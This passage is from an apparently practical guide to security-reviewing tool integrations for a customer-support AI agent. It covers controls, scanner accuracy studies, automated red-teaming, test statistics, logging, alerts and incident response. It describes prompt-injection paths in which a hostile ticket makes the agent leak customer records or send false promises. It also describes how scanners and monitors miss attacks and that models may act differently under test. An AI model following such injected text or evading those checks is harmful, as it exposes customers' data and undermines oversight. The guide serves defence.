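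The answer should be one sentence that a manager without technical training can accept or refuse. Given the conditions in the table and the parcel-status tool, it might be "A hostile ticket could make the agent email its own customer a false promise of a refund." The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to estimate when an attacker can keep trying, so the reviewer should give more weight to impact and reversibility.

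### Controls, tests and a named owner

The sixth step is to choose controls that still work after the model has been deceived. The joint guide recommends some controls that may make an attack less likely, such as a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt, and others that limit the damage, such as constraints that agents cannot override, without clearly separating them. Only the controls that limit the damage change the answer to the fifth step. For the parcel-status tool, ordinary code chooses the address and filters the result, and a network proxy permits connections only to the three couriers.

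The company also needs to decide what happens when something fails. The agencies want an agent to stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. So if a courier returns a status that isn't on the list, the tool should return nothing and pass the ticket to a worker. The agencies also recommend preparing and testing a response to a compromised agent. Someone on duty has to know how to turn off the tool and revoke its credentials.

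Next, the reviewer states which tests the integration must pass, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has already built the tool may be tempted to argue that a failure doesn't matter. Four requirements follow from the earlier steps:

- The parcel-status tool refuses any web address or parcel number that the model supplies.
- Nothing outside the list of statuses reaches the model, whatever the courier returns.
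- The account lookup refuses every account except the one behind the ticket.
- A worker can turn the tool off within five minutes.

Last, the company records its decision, an owner and an expiry date. The agencies want organisations' policies to define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. The head of customer support is a better owner than the security reviewer, because she benefits from the tool and can decide to stop using it. She needs to accept the sentence from the fifth step in writing.

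An expiry date on the approval makes someone review the integration again even if nobody has reported a change. Six months is a reasonable starting period, since both MCP and Anthropic's leading Opus model changed between July and September 2026 alone. If nobody renews the approval, the host should stop offering the tool to the model, because people can ignore a reminder email.

### The completed review

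| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Need | About 160 courier links and 20 error-page links a day. Ordinary code can answer the first, and a new field on the ticket form can replace most of the second |
| 2. Inventory | Three existing tools, one model at a dated version, two databases, three couriers and one web library. No outside tool server |
| 3. Paths | One now. Four with the general fetcher, but still one with the parcel-status tool |
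| 4. Permissions | The existing tools can reach every ticket, account and email address, which is far more than they need |
| 5. Worst remaining action | As requested: the agent sends any customer's records to an attacker's website. With the conditions: it emails a false promise to the customer whose ticket it is handling |
| 6. Controls | A token for one record, access to one ticket, an email recipient set by code, fixed parcel statuses, and a proxy that permits three couriers |
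| 7. Tests | The four requirements above, all passed before release |
| 8. Decision | General fetcher refused. Parcel-status tool approved for six months once the conditions are in place. Owner: head of customer support |

The general fetcher would save at most 20 minutes of work a day compared with the narrower design, but it would add three ways to steal data. One of them requires only a hostile ticket, and email approval can't block it. For a company that holds payment records, the time saved isn't worth the added risk.

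The product team could fairly reply that the company now has to build and maintain connections to three couriers, whereas one fetcher would have handled them all. Adding a fourth courier would take more work. The narrower tool could also fail when a courier changes its service, though staff could handle those tickets as they do now.

The verdict depends on the number of links. If customers sent 500 error-page links a day and the new form field didn't help, opening them by hand would take more than eight hours a day. The company could then have a separate agent, with no access to accounts or email, open the pages and return only an error code from a fixed list, but that design would need its own review.

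The company needs to set a deadline for removing the existing agent's excessive permissions, independent of the request for the new tool. If removing them is only a condition for approving the tool, the product team could withdraw its request and leave the permissions in place.

### What should reopen the review

An approval applies to the agent that the reviewer examined. The NSA warns that an approved service can later gain access to sensitive resources "without triggering any review". Five kinds of change should reopen the review, but most don't require the company to repeat every step.

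| Change | How the company can detect it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or data source | The host finds something that isn't in the approved inventory | The path map, the permissions and the worst remaining action |
| A changed tool description | Its hash no longer matches | Reading the old and new text together, and checking whether the tool now asks for more data |
| A new model | Its version differs from the recorded one | The required tests |
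| Wider permissions | The identity system records a new scope or role | The permissions and the worst remaining action |
| A removed approval step | The host's settings differ from the approved copy | The worst remaining action, assuming that nobody checks the agent's calls |

Software should detect these changes wherever possible. An engineer who turns off an approval prompt to clear an urgent backlog may not think of it as a security change, and so may not report it.

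Some changes are harder to detect because the software stays the same. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that a company later uses to process sensitive information about people or assets at a location. The support agent's role could change similarly if the finance team began issuing refunds based on its summaries. A false sentence in a summary would then cost money, though no tool, description or permission had changed. The owner should therefore ask at each renewal who now uses the agent's output.

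A blocked action can also be a reason to review an integration again. The agencies recommend prioritizing cases in which a safeguard stopped an agent or a person refused its request. If the account lookup blocks a request for a second account twice in one morning, the control has worked, but somebody may be testing it.

### Matching the effort to the risk

Reviewers can't give every change this much attention. Suppose the company's agents change 60 times a month and a full review takes 16 hours. Fully reviewing every change would take 960 hours a month, or six full-time reviewers working 160 hours each. With fewer reviewers, reviews would become careless or fall months behind.

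The company can sort changes by how they affect the most harmful action the agent could still take. The number of lines changed is a poor measure, since a one-word edit can turn read access into write access.

| Tier | Which changes belong here | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | No change to what the model reads, which tools or model it uses, what the agent may do or who approves it | Automated checks | A security patch to a library inside a sandboxed tool |
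| Short review | A change to a description or model, or a new tool that adds no path, with the same worst remaining action | One reviewer, within a day | The parcel-status tool |
| Full review | A new source of untrusted text, private data store or outbound channel, wider permissions, or a removed approval step | The security team and the agent's owner | The general web-page fetcher |
| Exception | The worst remaining action could harm many customers or would be impossible to undo | A senior manager, in writing, for a limited time | A tool that pays refunds without a person's approval |

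If 40 of the 60 changes were automatic, 14 took an hour each, five needed full reviews of 16 hours each and one exception took 40 hours, the total would be 134 hours, which one reviewer could manage. The real mix would be different, so the company should record how long each tier takes and adjust the boundaries between tiers.

The parcel-status tool qualifies for the second tier only because the company redesigned it and limited the existing tools first. Product teams have a good reason to propose narrow tools, because those proposals get an answer within a day.

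Teams may also be tempted to split a large change into several small ones. One might add a field to the account lookup, another a new type of email, and a third a longer context window, and each could look harmless on its own. The reviewer should compare each new version with the one that last had a full review, not with the previous version. Someone should also check a few automatic approvals each month to see whether changes are being sorted correctly.

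### OWASP, NIST and MITRE compared

Three public frameworks, each with a different purpose, can help a reviewer avoid missing a risk or a control. The reviewer still needs the path map and still has to decide whether the fetcher is worth having.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is the easiest list of agent risks to use. Its ten categories are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. A reviewer can go through the list in an hour and ask how each risk might arise. For the general fetcher, the first three clearly apply, and insecure communication between agents doesn't.

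The categories overlap, however, and some of the examples are weak. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the GitHub demonstration as a supply chain vulnerability, although GitHub's server worked as intended and the attack began with text in an issue. Goal hijacking would fit at least as well. They cite Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse and describe the list's risks as "not theoretical", but AWS found that the malicious code in Amazon Q never ran. A reviewer should use the list to think of questions and not spend long deciding which category an attack belongs to.

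ATLAS is more detailed and more useful for the path map. It breaks attacks into techniques, grouped under 16 goals such as gaining access or stealing data. Each technique has a maturity rating (feasible, demonstrated or realized) and a label for the kinds of system it affects. MITRE also labels each case study as an exercise or an incident, so a reviewer can distinguish Zenity's demonstration from an attack on a real victim. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project helped add or update more than 45 techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. New releases now come out monthly.

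MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* can help a reviewer find outbound channels they would otherwise miss. It explains that an attacker can hide stolen data in the inputs of any tool that writes something, and its examples include email, shared documents, customer records and generated images. If outsiders can see a field that the support agent updates, that field belongs on the map. The technique's page in MITRE's companion catalogue of defences doesn't yet list any of the digital artifacts that would link the technique to defences, so the reviewer still has to choose the control.

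The Five Eyes guide recommends ATLAS and OWASP's work for threat modelling, but warns that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language-model applications may miss attacks specific to agents. The warning is less relevant to OWASP's newer list, which the guide includes in its further reading. ATLAS has also added many agent techniques, though neither catalogue can include an attack that nobody has reported.

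NIST's planned overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for organisations, would help most with the sixth step. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance that adapts a standard baseline to a particular use. A reviewer could use an overlay for agents to decide which controls to require, and an auditor could check those controls against it. NIST intends organisations to use the overlays with their existing controls, which fits the Five Eyes advice.

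However, no agent overlay is available yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, proposes separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. So far, the project has released a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI rather than agents. It changed its name from COSAiS after an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so reviewers may need to search for both names.

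| Framework | What it gives a reviewer | Where it helps most | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A short list of risks with examples | Checking that the review has not left out a kind of risk | Work out which risks matter for this agent |
| MITRE ATLAS | Detailed techniques, case studies and some mitigations | Mapping paths and naming the worst remaining action | Select the relevant entries from a large catalogue |
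| NIST control overlays | Eventually, specific controls to require and audit | Choosing controls | Adapt the general SP 800-53 catalogue until an agent overlay appears |

None of the three publishers presents evidence that its framework reduces incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name companies that refer to OWASP's earlier work on agents or have built it into their products, which shows that people use it. Cunningham and Dotter count additions to ATLAS rather than attacks prevented. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. This is useful testimony from practitioners, but it doesn't compare teams that use ATLAS with teams that don't. NIST's agent overlays can't have prevented any incidents yet.

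Comparing incident rates between companies that use a framework and companies that don't would not show whether the framework helps, because a company that adopts one probably also spends more on security in other ways. A better test would be to give several review teams the same designs with known flaws, randomly assign a framework to some teams, and count the flaws each team finds. There is no such evidence for the eight steps either. Before relying on them, a company can have reviewers apply them to a few integrations that later caused trouble, without knowing what went wrong, and check whether the reviewers find the problem.

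## Testing before approval and monitoring afterwards

Three of the four tests that the reviewer set for the parcel-status tool don't involve a language model. An engineer can call the tool with a made-up parcel number, have a fake courier return a page of hostile text, and ask the account lookup for a stranger's record. Ordinary code accepts or rejects each input, so repeating a test gives the same result. The fourth test involves timing a worker. Testing how the support agent handles a deceptive ticket is harder, because the agent may behave differently each time and an attacker can keep changing the ticket.

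### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | A dangerous route through a tool's code, such as an unchecked argument that reaches a database | How the model will use the tool, or what code a remote supplier is running |
| Scan of tool descriptions | Text that resembles known hidden instructions | Flaws in the code, or instructions in unfamiliar wording |
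| Fixed set of attacks | Whether known attacks work on this agent, and whether a change has made it weaker | How the agent copes with an attacker who changes approach |
| Testing by people or programs that adapt | That a working attack exists, if the testers find one | That no attack exists, if they don't |

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that a test is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence the question requires. For example, reading code can't establish how a running agent behaves, and one hostile message can't establish how robust a model is. The paper also recommends the sufficient method that takes the least work. If the account lookup takes its account number from the token, reading the code for ten minutes and making a few direct calls provides better evidence than a thousand conversations with the agent.

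### How often scanners are wrong

A scanner's accuracy depends on both how many bad items it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) measured both for two scanners, using 130 tool servers with known flaws in how they handle arguments and 130 without. Cisco's scanner used a language model to judge tools from their descriptions. It flagged harmless tools because they sounded powerful, and missed flaws in code it never examined. MCPSafetyScanner probed running servers but often failed to reach the flawed code.

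*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on sessions with tool servers that an attacker might have tampered with. The scanner, set to match fixed text patterns instead of using a model, missed reworded instructions and changes that affected only a tool's code.

Two other studies tested scanners for skills, the instruction packages that agents load. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections and held some back to test the scanners on unfamiliar material. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used a smaller set of 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

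| Scanner | Test set | Bad items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 260 tool servers | 36% | 43% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 260 tool servers | 27% | 25% |
| Cisco, with text patterns | Sessions with tool servers | 16% | 16% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | Held-back skill collections | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | Held-back skill collections | 25% | 50% |
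| SkillSpector, without its language model | Held-back skill collections | 0% | 0.6% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 140 skills | 91% | 55% |

When Cisco's tool-server scanner used text patterns, it flagged tampered and clean sessions about equally often, so its results did little to distinguish them. Cisco's skill scanner detected 2.5% of malicious skills in one study and 91% in another. The studies tested different skills and used different rules for turning alerts into a verdict. Wang and colleagues counted only alerts rated high or critical, and scanned only each skill's main instructions. A security team therefore needs to ask which settings and threshold produced an advertised score.

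Developers' own tests give much better results. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports that its scanner caught 95% of the bad skills in a benchmark called SkillTrustBench and flagged 7% of the harmless ones. Yang and colleagues report that, on the same benchmark, their scanner caught 99.7% of the bad skills and flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It flagged 18.7% of the harmless ones when it ran on GPT-5.5. Tencent, where Yang and colleagues work, built both their scanner and the benchmark, so a test on independent material would be more convincing.

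Running several scanners doesn't give a clear answer, because they disagree. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the three scanners that ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace, applies to its skills. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. Two experienced reviewers judged a sample of 180 skills from a pool of 276. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills in the pool that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. "Needs a closer look" is a broader category than "malicious", so these are not all missed attacks. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners examined 27,111 skills from another marketplace, and all five flagged only 33 of the same skills.

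Code scanners are more reliable for some flaws than for others. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), one person checked 294 findings from a scanner of tool-server code and confirmed 56%. Findings based on a simple pattern, such as a dependency with no fixed version, were right 79–93% of the time. Findings that depended on what the program later did with a value were right only 17–24% of the time.

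False alarms matter most when bad items are rare. Suppose a company considers 1,000 skills, 20 of them malicious. A scanner that catches 91% of malicious skills and flags 55% of harmless ones would flag about 18 malicious skills and 539 harmless ones, so a reviewer would read about 31 reports for each malicious skill found. A scanner that catches 2.5% of malicious skills and flags 1.1% of harmless ones would flag about 11 harmless skills and probably no malicious ones. Findings are worth investigating, but a clean scan isn't a reason to approve a skill.

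### Testing with an attacker that adapts

A red team acts as an attacker. Yang and colleagues describe an automated red team for agents that outsiders can reach only through conversation. The red team first finds out what the agent can do. Four programs then each try one kind of attack in parallel: leaking data, misusing tools, planting instructions in content the agent processes, and exceeding the user's authority. Each program reads the agent's last reply before choosing its next message, and a final stage checks the findings. In their tests of tool servers, Yang and colleagues judge the tool's response rather than the message that prompted it, because the testers wrote that message.

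*VIPER-MCP* measured how much this kind of adaptation helps testers find flawed tools through an agent. Code analysis first finds a tool whose arguments might reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs commands. A language model then refines its requests to an agent round by round, much as in the search by Nasr and colleagues, until the agent calls that tool with a test value. Monitoring inside the server records whether the value reaches the function.

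The full method confirmed a flaw in 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers. When each round started from a random earlier request instead of the most promising one, the method confirmed flaws in only 77. One reason is that agents often tidied up an odd-looking value before sending it, so a failed first attempt didn't mean the server was safe. The researchers also ran the method on 39,884 public repositories and found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

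The choice of attacking model mattered even more. In a comparison of smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini confirmed flaws in at least 83 of the 130 servers, whichever model ran the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed flaws in at most two, because it refused to write the attacks. A company whose automated red team finds nothing should therefore check that the attacking model attempted the attacks.

These results come from the method's developers. The attacking model also wrote the user's own request rather than a ticket from a stranger, so the study doesn't show how often a support agent would obey hostile text in a ticket. To find out, the company needs testers who write such tickets. They should start with only what a customer can see, then repeat the work with full knowledge of the design. Human testers are worth including because they found attacks that the automated search missed in tests by Nasr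 and colleagues.

### Testing an agent that varies between runs

The company should build a copy of the support agent for these tests, with the same dated model version, instructions, settings and permissions. The copy needs every tool, because testers who connect only one can't find an attack that requires two. It uses invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test network. Each invented record contains a unique phrase that testers can search for in outgoing messages.

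Testers should run each hostile ticket many times and judge the agent by its tool calls and the data it sent, because its reply to the customer may look perfect even if it accessed another customer's account. Ordinary code can compare the calls with a list of what the task permits. This is faster than reading transcripts and gives the same result for the same calls.

It helps to count attempts separately from harm. If the agent tries to open a stranger's account and the lookup refuses, the integration has passed, but the model still followed the ticket's malicious instructions. A high number of attempts means the company depends heavily on that one refusal. The test set also needs harmless tickets, some with legitimate instructions such as "please use my new address", so that an agent that ignores every customer doesn't get full marks.

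The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing the agent with different tools, at different levels of autonomy and at different times. They also warn that models may behave differently when they appear to be under test, so the hostile tickets used in the tests should look like real customer tickets. They add that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

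### Three hundred runs without a failure

Suppose the agent handles 300 hostile tickets without once doing something harmful. If the true chance of failure is *p* per run, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. With *n* = 300, the 95% upper bound is about 1% per run. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who sent a hundred tickets would succeed about once on average.

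The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers wrote 30 tickets and ran each ten times, the 300 runs may provide much less information than 300 independent runs would. In the extreme case, where each ticket either always works or never does, the testers have in effect only 30 independent runs, and the bound is about 10%. If all 300 runs use the same ticket, the bound applies only to that ticket.

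The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. Testing the agent on three hundred tickets that claim a manager's approval reveals little about whether it would follow instructions hidden in an attachment. If the team changes the agent's instructions after a failure and repeats the same tickets, a clean result may only mean that the agent now handles those tickets correctly. The team should set aside some tickets and use them only in the final test.

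### What to record for each tool call

Testing can't cover every attack, so the company also needs records to reconstruct what happened. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. For the support agent, each log entry could contain the time, a session number, the call's position in the session and the following details.

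| Field | Example | What it helps an investigator to do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The worker, and the ticket number | Find out who started the task |
| Agent identity | The support agent's own identifier | Separate its calls from the worker's |
| Model version | The dated version, with the version of the instructions | Repeat the run in a test |
| Tool and description hash | Account lookup, with its approved hash | Notice a tool that has changed |
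| Arguments | The account number, or an email's recipient | See what the agent asked for |
| Origin of inputs | The ticket and earlier results in the context window | Find the hostile text |
| Approval | The worker or rule that allowed the call, and what the worker saw | Tell a bad decision from a missing one |
| Result | Success or refusal, the records returned and a hash | Work out which customers are affected |

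The host can record in the origin field which texts were in the context window, but it can't determine which of them caused the call. Designs such as FIDES, which label data as it moves, can narrow down the possible causes.

Logging exact parameters can capture a customer's whole payment history, which would make the log a target for thieves. The main log should never contain passwords, access tokens or card numbers. It can identify a token by a reference number, and a customer by an account number instead of a name. An ordinary hash doesn't hide a short value such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results. For such values, the company should use a hash that requires a secret key. Investigators will still want the full tickets and emails, which the company can keep in a separate encrypted store for perhaps 30 days, with few readers and a record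 of who opened what.

The agent must not be able to write to the log or delete from it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Log entries also contain text from strangers, so if a company uses a language model to summarise its logs, attackers can try to manipulate that model too.

### Alerts that someone will act on

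A deceived agent's malicious calls look like its ordinary work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection software tuned to normal behaviour can miss an attacker who acts under a trusted agent's identity. The most useful alerts therefore compare a call with the task it was supposed to serve, or compare two records that ought to match:

- The account lookup refuses a request for an account that has nothing to do with the ticket.
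- The mail server has sent a message to someone who isn't in the agent's log. This could have exposed postmark-mcp, the email tool that added a hidden recipient.
- A tool's description or the model's version differs from the approved one.
- Somebody uses a ticket's token from another machine.
- Somebody opens an invented customer record that no ticket concerns.

These should almost never go off in normal work, so a person can look into each one. Software that looks for unusual patterns is harder to use because it raises more false alarms. If the agent makes 6,000 calls a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, the company gets 60 false alarms a day, which would take ten hours to check at ten minutes each. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* also tested a standard rule engine that watches what programs ask of the operating system, and reports that it raised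 too many false alarms, the opposite of Cisco's scanner, which missed too much.

Unusual patterns, such as a jump in lookups per ticket, are still worth recording. The company can review them weekly or let them trigger a response that causes little disruption. The agencies suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the host could turn the agent's next emails into drafts for a worker to check.

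### A suspected compromise of the support agent

Suppose a customer complains that a support email contained a stranger's payment history, and the company hasn't yet narrowed the agent's permissions. The cause could be a model's mistake or an attack, but the first steps are the same.

1. **Stop the agent.** The person on duty turns off its tool calls at the host and holds any emails still waiting to go out. Closing the chat window isn't enough, because other sessions may be running. Staff take the urgent tickets.
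2. **Revoke its tokens.** This includes refresh tokens and the keys that the tool servers hold. Someone then tries an old token to make sure it fails. Some servers check a token's signature without asking the system that issued it, and will accept the token until it expires, so those servers may need a separate block.
3. **Preserve the logs.** A colleague does this at the same time, before anyone restarts or reinstalls anything. The copy includes the saved context windows, the tickets, the tool descriptions and the agent's stored notes. The company asks the model's provider and any outside tool suppliers to keep their logs too.
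4. **Find the affected records.** Investigators begin with the database's and mail server's own logs, since a hostile tool may have acted without a recorded call. They list every account the agent opened and every message it sent, then search other tickets for the same text. They shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did, because the attacker's text may still influence its answer.
5. **Clear the stored memory.** The company removes notes, summaries and queued tasks that the agent saved after it first read the hostile ticket, or restores an older copy. It also quarantines the ticket. Otherwise, the agent could read it again within minutes of restarting.
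6. **Restore the agent.** Engineers reinstall approved versions, issue new credentials and limit the agent to the current ticket's account. It starts on a small share of tickets, with a worker approving each email.
7. **Review it again.** Testers run the hostile ticket and many variations of it on the test copy, and add them to the permanent test set. The agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding what in the whole system let an incident happen. In this case, "the model obeyed a ticket" would be an incomplete answer, because the agent also had access to every account.

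If the evidence shows only a mistake, the company can skip the search for hostile text, but the stranger's data has still leaked.

### Who has to be told, and when

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products on the EU market. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, including those in products already on sale. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due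 a month after the fuller notification.

The support company doesn't become a manufacturer by running an agent for its own staff. It would probably have these duties if it sold the agent, and so would a business that sells a tool server for others to install. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a successful prompt injection against a commercial agent may well count. Regulators will have to decide what a final report should contain when the manufacturer can reduce the weakness but can't remove it.

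For the leaked payment history, the General Data Protection Regulation matters more. The company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the affected customers is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only of high-risk breaches, so the company should check which version is in force. Organisations covered by the EU's NIS2 directive, in sectors such as energy and health, must also send a first warning about a significant incident within 24 hours. Contracts with business customers may set shorter deadlines.

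A lawyer should work out which of these duties apply before an incident occurs, and put the deadlines and contact details in the response plan. The data protection rules expressly allow a company to supply information in stages, so it shouldn't delay the first notice until investigators have traced every record.
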